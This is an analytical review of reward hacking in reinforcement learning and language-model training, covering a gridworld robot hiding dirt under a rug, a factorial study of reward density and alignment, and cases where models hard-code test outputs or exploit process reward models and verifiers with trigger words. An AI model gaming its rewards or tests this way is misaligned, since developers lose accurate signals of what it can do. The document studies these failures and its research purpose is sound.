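Hilda Adwubi Osei's *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* includes a small example of this. A cleaning robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt the robot puts in the bin. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug, which makes the cell look just as clean to the sensor.

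Once the robot is on a dirty cell, it can cover the dirt in one action. To dispose of the dirt properly, it must vacuum, travel to the bin and empty the load. The robot has six possible actions, so if it chooses at random, it covers the dirt on its next action one time in six. If the bin is three cells away in a straight line, the shortest disposal takes five correct actions in a row, which happens one time in 7,776. The robot can also take longer routes to the bin, which raises its chance of disposal somewhat, but it is still far more likely to cover the dirt first.

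The robot's early discoveries matter because it explores less as training goes on. Osei had it act entirely at random at first, then reduced the share of random actions to 5 percent over 300 of its 500 training episodes. By then, a robot that had settled on covering rarely tried anything else.

After training, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. It had covered two cells and delivered nothing to the bin. The 23 is less impressive than it sounds because a robot that did nothing would score 20 for the cells that were clean from the start.

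Osei had added potential-based shaping to the sparse reward in this experiment because so few cells mattered. The shaping drew the robot toward the nearest dirt and, if it was carrying a load, toward the bin. This got the robot to the dirt, where it could earn the proxy reward by either method. The shaping could not remove the exploit, because potential-based shaping does not change how the underlying reward ranks policies, even where that ranking is wrong. In the corridor, the arrival reward was sound, so removing the loop was enough.

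The exploit was easier to discover, and it could also earn reward sooner, so a robot that had found both methods would still have had a reason to prefer the rug. The sensor's reward goes up as soon as the robot vacuums a cell, and emptying the load into the bin adds nothing. Suppose the robot is already carrying dirt, and the next dirty cell is three steps away, or seven by way of the bin. If it goes directly and covers the dirt with the rug, its next point arrives on the fourth action. If it empties its load first and then vacuums the dirt, the point arrives on the ninth. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, the point is worth 0.86 in the first case and 0.66 in the second.

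Osei's attempt to fix the problem gives better evidence that discovery mattered too. She deducted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 points if it ended an episode still carrying some. Covering now lost more points than it gained, so disposal was the better choice. She also showed the robot 20 recorded episodes of proper disposal and kept mixing them into its training. It stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units, with the same proxy score of 23. In an earlier version, new experience had gradually overwritten the recordings in the robot's memory, and its true reward fell back toward that of the original robot. The robot therefore seems to have needed help to find and keep using the longer route, even when covering lost points. Osei gives no scores for the earlier version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the recordings.

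Every robot was trained on the same layout, with the dirt, the bin and the starting position fixed, and its scores come from a single test. Osei also ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One that always covered dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while one that always used the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. The sensor barely distinguishes the two policies on any layout, but we don't know how often a robot trained on other layouts would learn to cover dirt.

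Dense rewards help most when the intended behaviour earns the most but the agent gets stuck on an exploit that earns less. Suppose Osei's robot earned 10 points for each unit of dirt it put in the bin and 1 point for each unit it covered. Disposal would be the better policy, but a robot that explored at random would usually discover covering first and might never learn to use the bin. Potential-based rewards for picking up dirt and approaching the bin could help it find disposal without creating new exploits. If covering earned as much as disposal, the same rewards might not prevent hacking. Whether density helps therefore depends on how well the underlying reward matches the true objective, and adding intermediate rewards can't make up for a poor match.

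### Rewards that pay only for success

A designer could avoid loops by rewarding the agent only when it completes the task, but the agent can still hack this reward if the test for success is incomplete. In the pushing task from OpenAI's follow-up, an arm has to move a block to a target position on a table. The default reward is sparse, and according to the current documentation from Farama, which maintains the task, the block counts as delivered when it is within 5 centimetres of the target. *Specification Gaming Examples* records a 2018 report, from a user named Chopra, that an arm trained with hindsight replay had got the block to the target by moving the table.

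This case involved no intermediate rewards, and rewarding the agent for reducing the block's distance from the target would also have rewarded moving the table. The designer would need to check that the table had stayed still, or make it immovable in the simulation.

A learned test for success can fail less predictably. In a 2019 case that the same list attributes to Singh, researchers trained an image classifier to recognise when a robot had pushed a green object onto a red marker, and used the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot found a peculiar arm position that the classifier scored at 1.0, even though the object was nowhere near the marker. The classifier's training data had included no failures of that kind.

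## A factorial experiment that varied density and alignment together

If dense rewards help only when the underlying reward is sound, an experiment that varies density alone could find that it helps or that it doesn't, depending on the reward it starts from. In July 2025, Shihab and colleagues varied density and alignment in the same experiment. They reported that dense rewards and well-aligned rewards each made hacking less common, and that alignment had the larger effect. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reported the same results and described the detection software in detail. The experiment is the most direct test so far, but its results are hard to trust because of how the researchers measured hacking and what they left out.

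### Eight kinds of reward

A factorial design tests every combination of its factors. Shihab and colleagues varied three factors, each with two levels: density (sparse or dense), alignment (low or high) and the complexity of the reward function (simple or complex). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of reward. They trained agents on each kind in five custom environments, with 15 seeds per environment, for 8 × 5 × 15 = 600 training runs.

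Every run is used in all three comparisons. The 300 runs with dense rewards have the same mix of alignment levels, complexity levels and environments as the 300 with sparse rewards, so dense rewards cannot look better just because more of them were well aligned. Varying density and alignment together also shows whether density matters more at one level of alignment than at the other, which two separate experiments could not show.

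| Factor or combination | Effect on hacking frequency | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | −0.312 | 2.08 | < 0.001 |
| Density | −0.187 | 1.24 | < 0.001 |
| Complexity | +0.094 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| Alignment × complexity | −0.089 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Density × alignment | −0.076 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Density × complexity | +0.052 | 0.31 | 0.089 |

Each of the first three rows compares the two levels of one factor, averaged over everything else. A negative number means less hacking with dense rewards or high alignment, and a positive one means more hacking with complex rewards. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero.

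Cohen's d compares the size of an effect with the ordinary variation between runs. It is the difference between two group averages, M₁ and M₂, divided by the standard deviation s within the groups:

$$d = \frac{|M_1 - M_2|}{s}$$

By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large. If hacking rates follow a normal distribution, a d of 2.08 means that a randomly chosen high-alignment run hacks less than a randomly chosen low-alignment run about 93 percent of the time. The figure is 81 percent for dense against sparse rewards and 68 percent for simple against complex ones.

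The last three rows of the table are interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Under the usual convention for this kind of design, a factor's effect is its average effect plus the interaction when the other factor is high, and its average effect minus the interaction when the other factor is low. Density then changes hacking frequency by −0.187 − 0.076 = −0.263 when alignment is high, but only by −0.187 + 0.076 = −0.111 when alignment is low.

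We would expect this pattern from the corridor and cleaning robot examples, since intermediate rewards can guide an agent to the goal but cannot fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Similarly, complexity raises hacking by 0.183 when alignment is low but by only 0.005 when alignment is high, perhaps because extra reward terms do little damage if the reward as a whole still tracks the goal.

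The evidence is weakest for the interactions, however. With six tests, a common correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the three main effects remain significant.

### Percentages or percentage points

Shihab and colleagues describe the alignment effect as "31.2% lower hacking rates", which could mean a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If low-alignment agents hacked in 40 percent of episodes, high-alignment agents would hack in 27.5 percent under the first reading and 8.8 percent under the second. They do not report a hacking rate for any of the eight kinds of reward, so we cannot check which they mean.

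The table looks like the output of a standard analysis, in which the effects would be differences between hacking rates, in percentage points. If so, we can work out the lowest rates that fit the results. The rate for dense, well-aligned rewards can't be below zero, and the reported effects determine how much higher the rates are for the other three combinations of density and alignment.

| | High alignment | Low alignment |
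|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 38.8% |
| Sparse | 26.3% | 49.9% |

These minimum rates average about 29 percent. The researchers' earlier study of hacking in existing environments included three custom testbeds, and the rates that Akter and colleagues plot for them average about 28 percent. The factorial experiment's average would therefore have to be at least that high, even if dense, well-aligned rewards led to no hacking. If software did the counting, a rate of zero would be unrealistic, because the detectors' published accuracy implies that they flag about 6 percent of clean episodes. That would raise the minimum average to about 35 percent.

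An average of 35 percent is possible in environments built to provoke hacking, but the researchers do confuse rates with differences between rates elsewhere. The 2025 version states that hacking rates are 31.2 percent higher in environments with discrete actions, such as pressing a joystick button, than in those with continuous ones. But 31.2 percent is the reported rate for Atari games, which have discrete actions. The rate for simulated robots, which have continuous actions, is 18.4 percent. The Atari rate is therefore 12.8 percentage points higher, or about 70 percent higher.

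### What counted as high or low

The researchers also do not explain how they set the levels of density, alignment and complexity, so a "dense" reward might arrive on every step or every tenth step, and a "low-alignment" proxy might leave out a minor penalty or reward the opposite of the goal.

We therefore cannot conclude that alignment matters more than density in general. A factor can appear to matter more because the experiment varied it over a wider range. Suppose both properties were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared alignments of 0.1 and 0.9 but densities of 0.4 and 0.6. The reported effects would then be 0.39 per unit of alignment and 0.94 per unit of density, which would reverse the ranking.

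We also don't know whether density and alignment varied independently. If Akter and colleagues made rewards denser by rewarding intermediate steps, they may also have changed which policy was best, as a reward for every step forward does in the corridor. Potential-based rewards would have avoided this, but they don't mention using them. They refer readers to an appendix for descriptions of the environments and the true objectives, but that appendix covers only the detection methods they used for comparison.

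### How the software detected hacking

In the earlier study, the researchers ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments with ten seeds each, for a total of 750 training runs. They collected 15,247 episodes, about 20 per run, but do not explain how they chose those episodes. They found that hacking mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, so a sample with more episodes from that period would have a higher rate of hacking.

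Three experts labelled the 2,156 episodes behind the 21.3 percent hacking rate. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Akter and colleagues acknowledge in a publication checklist that they left out the full instructions given to the experts, so we don't know whether the experts saw the proxy and true rewards while judging an episode.

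The researchers used the labels to test six automatic detectors.

| Detector | What raises a flag | Needs the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | An unusual ratio of proxy reward to true reward | Yes |
| Proxy optimisation | A fall of more than 0.5 in the correlation between proxy and true reward | Yes |
| Reward tampering | Unusual reward statistics, such as sudden jumps | No |
| Exploitation patterns | A score far outside the normal range | No |
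| Objective misalignment | An unusual sequence of actions | No |
| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the code that calculates the reward | No |

An episode counted as hacked when at least three detectors agreed. The software's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 78.4 percent, and its recall (the share of hacked episodes it caught) was 81.7 percent.

Shihab and colleagues do not state how they counted hacking in the factorial experiment. They probably used the detectors, because they report a precision of 77.1 percent and a recall of 83.4 percent for this experiment. It is unclear what they checked the detectors' flags against, because they write that all such figures come from the expert-labelled episodes, which belonged to the earlier study.

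One of the examples is also puzzling. Akter and colleagues describe an agent in the Atari game Breakout that tunnelled through a wall of bricks and let the ball bounce above it. They count this as a correct detection because the agent kept earning points without getting closer to finishing the level. But players earn points only by breaking bricks, and breaking them all finishes the level.

### Detectors that respond to alignment

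Two of the six detectors flag a gap between the proxy and the true reward. A low-alignment proxy has such a gap by design, whatever the agent does, so some of the difference in detected hacking between high and low alignment may come from the detectors.

Suppose the software's expected correlation, based on well-aligned rewards, is 0.9. A low-alignment proxy might have a correlation of 0.3 even when the agent acts at random. Because this is 0.6 below the expected value, the proxy optimisation detector raises a flag, and the ratio detector may well raise one too. The episode then needs only one more flag to count as hacked.

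The tampering detector is set to flag the most unusual 10 percent of training episodes. The action-sequence detector flags episodes that score more than two standard deviations above average, which is about 2 percent of them if the scores are normally distributed. If the two detectors are independent, at least one flags about 12 percent of ordinary episodes. All of those would count as hacked under the low-alignment proxy, but almost none would under the well-aligned proxy, because they would still need at least one more flag. Measured hacking would therefore differ by about 12 percentage points between the proxies even if no agent had exploited anything.

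A 12-point difference would explain only part of a 31.2-point effect. The bias could even be in the opposite direction. If the software learns a separate baseline for each reward, a low-alignment proxy's correlation can fall from 0.3 to −0.1 without triggering the detector, while a well-aligned proxy's fall from 0.9 to 0.3 triggers it. Akter and colleagues write that the software learns the expected correlation early in training and the usual ratio from normal episodes, but they don't mention whether it does so separately for each kind of reward.

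The two detectors may also be less independent than they appear. Akter and colleagues describe the ratio detector as using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, but the baseline they define is a single number, not a distribution. In one of their cases, a recommendation system had a correlation of 0.76 and a divergence of 0.24. These add up to 1, so the divergence may just be one minus the correlation. If so, a low correlation would trigger two of the three flags by itself.

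Two further results suggest this problem matters in practice. Removing either of these two detectors reduced accuracy more than removing any of the other four. The researchers also examined 50 false alarms by hand. In 18 percent of them, the agent had performed badly without hacking, and the software flagged it because the correlation between proxy and true reward was low.

### Detectors that respond to density

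The same false alarms could affect the comparison between dense and sparse rewards. An agent that rarely receives a reward may never learn the task, and the software may then flag its poor performance as hacking. Dense rewards would reduce these false alarms by helping agents learn, whether or not they reduced real hacking.

Sparse rewards can also leave the detectors' calculations undefined. The proxy optimisation detector measures correlation over windows of 50 steps. If no reward arrives in a window, the standard deviation of the reward is zero, and the correlation formula divides by it. The ratio detector has the same problem when the true reward is zero. The programmer has to decide how to handle these cases. Treating an undefined correlation as zero would make many empty windows look like hacking, while skipping those windows would flag none of them.

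If a window contains only one proxy reward, the correlation is defined but weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 on half of the 50 steps and 0 on the rest, and the proxy gives a single reward, on one of the good steps. The correlation is then only 0.14. If the proxy rewards a bad step instead, the correlation is −0.14. The largest possible fall is therefore 0.28, but the detector requires a fall of more than 0.5. In this case it would miss hacking under sparse rewards, and the benefit of density would be larger than reported.

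The exploitation detector errs in the other direction, by flagging legitimate successes. It calculates the range that contains the middle half of the scores and flags any score more than three times the width of that range above or below it. Suppose an agent with a sparse reward succeeds in 20 percent of episodes, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The middle half of its scores are all 0, so the range has no width and the detector would flag every success.

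Sudden jumps in reward can also trigger the tampering detector, and a sparse reward changes almost entirely in sudden jumps. In the sample of false alarms, 28 percent occurred because this detector flagged random variation in the reward as tampering.

Some of these errors would exaggerate the benefit of dense rewards and others would hide it. The direction of the total error depends on programming choices that the researchers do not describe. Expert labels for a few hundred episodes from the factorial experiment, spread evenly over the eight kinds of reward, would have shown how large the total error was.

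### P-values that do not fit 600 runs

The p-values in the results table do not match the number of runs. When an experiment splits N independent runs into two equal halves, the difference between the halves, measured in standard errors, is

$$t = d\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{2}$$

For complexity, d is 0.67. With 600 runs, t is 0.67 × 12.25 = 8.2, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, but Shihab and colleagues report 0.003. The table gives the same calculation for the interactions and the number of independent runs that would produce each reported p-value.

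| Comparison | Cohen's d | Reported p-value | p-value with 600 runs | Runs that fit the reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.67 | 0.003 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 83 |
| Density × alignment | 0.43 | 0.021 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 118 |
| Density × complexity | 0.31 | 0.089 | 0.0002 | 122 |
| Alignment × complexity | 0.51 | 0.012 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 101 |

The results for two of the interactions are consistent with about 120 data points, which is how many there would be if the researchers averaged each seed's results over the five environments (8 × 15 = 120). But averaging doesn't explain the other two rows, where 120 data points would give p-values of about 0.0004 for complexity and 0.006 for the interaction between alignment and complexity.

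The p-values may not be errors. Some researchers define an interaction as the full difference between a factor's two effects, which is twice the figure used here. Under that definition, the p-values for density's two interactions would fit about 480 runs. Runs in the same environment are also not fully independent, so if complexity increased hacking a lot in some environments and hardly at all in others, a careful analysis would give a much larger p-value than the simple formula does. Shihab and colleagues do not name the test they used, so we can't tell whether they made an error or did a more cautious analysis.

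The discrepancy hardly matters for the two main results. If the reported effect sizes are right, the density effect would have a p-value well below 0.001 even with 120 data points, and the alignment effect is larger, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Errors in measuring hacking are a more serious concern, because more runs would not remove them.

### The revised version

In January 2026, Shihab and colleagues revised their 2025 paper and gave it a new title. The factorial experiment no longer appears in the abstract, which now focuses on a method called the Evaluator Stress Test. The method changes something that a legitimate strategy should not depend on, such as small details of a simulation's physics, and checks whether the score stays high. Most of the new experiments apply the method to language models.

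Akter and colleagues published the factorial experiment in an appendix to their July 2026 conference paper, with every number in the results table unchanged. They still advise designers to put alignment first and to use dense rewards where possible.

The paper attributes its "unusually large effect sizes" to custom environments designed to maximise the contrast between conditions, and predicts smaller effects in real use. As a more realistic guide, it gives Cohen's d values of between 0.8 and 1.2 from three other simulations, of a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot. But it does not describe varying density or alignment in those simulations, so it is unclear what these values measure.

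The change of method also raises a question about the detectors. In 2025, Shihab and colleagues attributed the 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall to their six detectors. In 2026, they attributed the same figures, on the same 2,156 episodes, to the Evaluator Stress Test. The appendix on detecting hacking in reinforcement learning still describes the original six detectors, none of which changes the environment and rechecks the score.

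### How much weight the results can bear

The researchers warned that using the software's own labels to evaluate it would be circular, and they reported its accuracy only for episodes that experts had labelled. They also noted that detection may work less well outside simulations, and that their method requires a well-defined true objective, which designers often lack.

One strength of the design is that it crosses the two factors, which is the right way to separate the effects of density and alignment. Another is that it uses 15 seeds in each of five environments, more than most experiments on reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, used five seeds per task. The alignment result agrees with results from the exactly solved problems, where proxies closer to the true reward led to smaller falls in true return.

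The density result has less support from elsewhere. In the exactly solved problems, sparser rewards probably led to slightly smaller falls, although agents there did not have to learn by trial and error. If dense rewards do reduce hacking, it is probably because they help agents find the intended behaviour first. The factorial experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the researchers do not report how well the agents in each condition learned the task.

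A replication could settle much of this, but none seems to have appeared. Akter and colleagues wrote that they would release their code once the paper was accepted, but the published version has no link to it. Without the code, another team would have to guess how the researchers built the environments and set the levels of each factor.

*Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a smaller study done as a student project for a Stanford course, used reinforcement learning to train a controller to choose actions for a fixed language model repairing code. The controller stopped learning with a sparse reward and learned to hack a dense reward for intermediate steps. The project covers one task and one dense reward design, so it doesn't refute an average over five environments, but any such average depends on which kinds of dense reward the experimenter includes.

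## Reward density and reward accuracy in language-model training

Researchers training language models can often change how they score answers while keeping the model and the problems fixed. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or a second model, called the verifier, checks each answer. A mathematics verifier might compare the final number with an answer key, and a coding verifier might run the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails.

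### How a group of answers sets the size of an update

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula for how strongly the method reinforces answer i, called its advantage. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

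$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r stands for the rewards of all the answers in the group.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a hard problem, and one of them is an exploit that scores 1. If the other 15 score 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = 3.87. If seven of the others are genuine solutions that also score 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the exploit's advantage drops to 1.0. The genuine solutions have the same advantage, so together they receive seven-eighths of the reinforcement.

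Now suppose no answer solves the problem, but failed answers earn partial credit. Four of them score 0, four score 0.25, four score 0.5 and three score 0.75. The mean is then 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.306, so the exploit's advantage is 1.99. The answers that scored 0.75 have an advantage of 1.18, so training also reinforces near misses. But if every failed answer earned the same partial credit, the exploit's advantage would be 3.87 again, because subtracting the mean removes the shared credit and dividing by the standard deviation restores the remaining gap to its old size.

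| The other 15 answers | Exploit's advantage | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All score 0 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| Seven honest solutions, eight score 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Partial credit spread from 0 to 0.75 | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| All score 0.5 | 3.87 | 0.47 |

The last column matters because some versions of the method, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division. In those versions, equal partial credit weakens the exploit, by half in this example. A denser reward can therefore affect hacking differently under two algorithms that look nearly the same.

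The exploit's advantage also shrinks as more of the 16 answers use it. Once all of them do, they all score 1, every advantage is zero, and the model stops learning from that problem, whether or not it can solve it. This arithmetic doesn't explain how the model first comes to write the exploit.

### Partial credit for incomplete answers

Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, compared a sparse and a dense reward for a model that turns questions into database queries. The model first retrieves the columns it expects to need and then writes a query using only those columns. The sparse reward for retrieval required an exact match with a target, which was the set of columns that had most often led to correct queries. The dense reward was a graded score:

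$$\text{reward} = \text{coverage} - 0.5 \times \text{noise}$$

Coverage is the share of a successful query's columns that the model selected, measured against the successful query that gives the highest share. Noise is the share of the model's selected columns that no successful query used.

| Retrieval reward | Retrieval score | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 63.6% |
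| Dense | 62.3% (+0.8) | 62.1% (−1.5) |
| Sparse | 64.2% (+2.7) | 65.3% (+1.7) |

Both columns give the percentage of queries that returned the right result. For the retrieval score, a separate, fixed model wrote the queries.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the dense reward may have led to reward hacking, because it favours selections that look reasonable but are incomplete. If a query needs four columns, a selection with three of them earns 0.75, even though the missing column may make the query impossible to write. They did not count such cases, and they also offer another explanation. The same model handled retrieval and query writing, and under the dense reward the updates for retrieval were about twice as large as those for query writing through much of training, so the model may have learned less about writing queries.

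The two rewards also had different targets. If one successful query used a name and a city and another used a name and a postcode, selecting all three columns earns full reward under the dense scheme and none under the sparse one. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that denser rewards are always better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of density.

Coding tasks allow a simpler kind of partial credit, a reward for the fraction of tests a program passes. *X-Coder* (2026) used this reward, and its researchers inspected 700 of the trained model's programs by hand and found hacks in 60 of them (8.6 percent). In 56 cases the program hard-coded sample inputs and outputs it had memorised, and in the other four it returned a constant or a degenerate guess. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test. Since 134 of the 700 programs failed overall, hacks made up 44 percent of the failures,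 which suggests that the model resorts to hacks when it can't solve the problem. *X-Coder* gives no comparable count for a model trained on an all-or-nothing reward, so we can't tell whether partial credit encouraged the hard-coding.

Partial credit makes training less sensitive to faulty tests. *X-Coder* reports that 5.27 percent of its test labels are wrong. If errors were independent and each problem had 20 tests, about two-thirds of problems would have at least one wrong test. An all-or-nothing reward would give a correct program zero on those problems, while a reward for the fraction of tests passed would lower its score by only about 5 percent on average across all problems.

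The group calculation suggests that honest solutions weaken an exploit more reliably than partial credit does, since partial credit helps only when it gives failed attempts different rewards. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that rewarding each test passed, instead of only passing all tests, made no significant difference to hacking, while easier problems reduced it.

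### Rewards for each reasoning step

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer matches the answer key. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps and usually comes from a process reward model, a second model trained to evaluate whether each step is sound.

Opinions differ on whether process reward models are easier to hack than models that score only the final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process reward models as harder to hack, citing the guarantee behind potential-based shaping. That guarantee does not cover a system that adds up the scores of all the steps instead of rewarding changes in score from one step to the next.

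Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up a process reward model's scores can ruin training almost at once. They trained models on about 8,000 competition mathematics problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. The model had learned to write introductory thinking steps, which scored well, without solving the problem.

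Their remedy was to score an answer by its worst step. In an invented example, an honest attempt has three steps that score 0.8, 0.7 and −0.5, the last because of a mistake. A second answer consists of ten harmless remarks that score 0.3 each. Summing the steps gives the honest attempt 1.0 and the second answer 3.0, and adding more remarks would widen the gap. Scoring by the worst step gives them −0.5 and 0.3. Adding remarks no longer helps, but the second answer still scores higher because it attempts nothing and so contains no mistakes.

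As we would therefore expect, this rule delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but around step 270 the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model read each answer from left to right, so its scores for these openings could not depend on whether a solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone.

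They then added an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems, and training remained stable. The table shows the best saved version of one model under each reward, so it leaves out the damage after hacking began.

| Reward | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Outcome reward on every problem | 48.3% |
| Worst-step process reward | 49.3% |
| Worst-step process reward, with outcome reward on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

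Models trained with process rewards needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as with outcome rewards. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards on another model, training collapsed at step 365. The answer checker had started to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and the model adopted this pattern in only about five updates.

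The worst-step rule differs from the sum in both structure and density. In practice, it puts nearly all of an answer's reward on a single step, which makes it sparser than the sum if we count rewarded steps. The worst-step result therefore does not prove that structure matters rather than density.

Process rewards can also favour style. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models on process rewards alone, and they got near-perfect process scores while their accuracy stagnated. The paper attributes 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. According to Gupta and Joshi, that share vanished when the researchers rephrased the answers.

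Other fixes limit when a process reward can count. Posterior-GRPO, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists among methods that combine process and outcome rewards, rewards the reasoning behind a program only if the program passes its tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model to score whole answers, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.11 to 31.16 percent. They avoided this hacking by using the reward model only when every answer in a group had failed. In those groups every outcome reward is zero and provides no training signal, so the process reward can rank failed answers against each other but can never rank one above a correct answer. Neither fix helps if the exploit is a wrong answer that the outcome check accepts.

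### Two student projects on density

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, compared three levels of reward density using one training algorithm. Gernitis mainly wanted to find out how many extra parameters a model needs to learn from each reward, so the project covered 54 runs with different parameter counts. The model received the outcome reward once per answer and the process reward at the end of each line of reasoning. It received the densest reward on every token, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. This reward was higher the more likely a larger "teacher" model was to have written the same token.

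| Reward | Highest average accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, once per answer | about 52% | about 52% |
| Process, once per line | about 48% | about 0% |
| Teacher, once per token | about 43% | about 43% |

Accuracy before training was 37.5 percent. Only the process reward led to collapse, at every model size. The models wrote longer and longer reasoning until they reached the length limit and stopped giving a final answer. If density caused hacking, the denser teacher reward should have done even worse.

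Gernitis blames the way the process rewards added up. The algorithm compared each line's score with the group average and credited the line with its own result plus those of all later lines. If every line scores half a standard deviation above average, the first line gets an advantage of 5 in a ten-line answer and 20 in a forty-line answer. The spread of advantages under the process reward peaked at about nine times the level under the teacher reward. That peak came at step 28 on average, well before the answers reached the length limit, so very large updates may have destabilised the model before it had much to gain from padding.

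The teacher reward differed in more than density. The algorithm did not sum it over later tokens, and it came from a competent model whose long answers do end in a result. Answers under this reward also grew to the length limit but still contained final answers. The project shows that a very dense reward can be safe, but not which of these differences made this one safe.

The other 2026 Stanford student project is the code-repair study from the previous section, whose controller could choose to edit, test or stop. It could earn the main reward only by stopping, but the dense reward added small rewards for useful steps, such as running the tests after an edit. In four of five runs, the controller solved 80 to 90 percent of unseen problems early in training. By the end, it solved none in any of the five runs. Running tests made up 31 percent of the controller's actions, compared with 8 percent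 under a reward given only at the end, and stopping made up 4 percent instead of 19 percent.

The collapse happened even though the students had already limited the testing bonus to the first test after each edit. The reward still had at least one other loop, because it rewarded every failing test that an edit fixed and did not penalize breaking the test again, just as the corridor agent was not penalized for stepping backwards. Both projects show the mechanism clearly, but they trained small models for short runs, so their hacking rates are weak evidence about larger systems.

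### Random and systematic verifier errors

When a verifier supplies the reward, its errors are the main gap between the proxy and the true objective. Earlier research studied learned reward models, which give graded scores. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for how hacking develops when a language model trains against a learned reward model. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, training eventually over-optimises a learned proxy. More recent experiments vary the errors of verifiers that only accept or reject.

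A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, a false negative. If it makes these errors at random, with rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A verifier that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.9, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. As long as J is positive, right answers receive more reward on average, and training should still favour them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent when the rewards had no errors. However, a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent.

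A model can learn to cause a verifier's systematic errors, because they depend on something in the answer, but it can't learn to cause random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect verifier for long sums of decimal numbers. The verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly" in one condition and "python" in another. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracies as 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for the perfect verifier.

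Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because the model also learned the habits that went with each word. Most answers that opened with "Certainly" went on to do the sum properly. Once nearly every answer contained the word and so scored 1, learning stalled. Answers with "python" contained code that the model could not run, followed by an invented output, so rewarding them taught the model to stop doing arithmetic.

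Egashira and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call the conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the set of answers containing it, S with the subscript t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, a perfect verifier gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58. In the experiments, triggers that were common at the start led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could learn to use them.

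A verifier that was more accurate at the start of training sometimes led to worse results. In another condition, the verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. A second verifier accepted these near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training against it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model to keep overestimating or underestimating.

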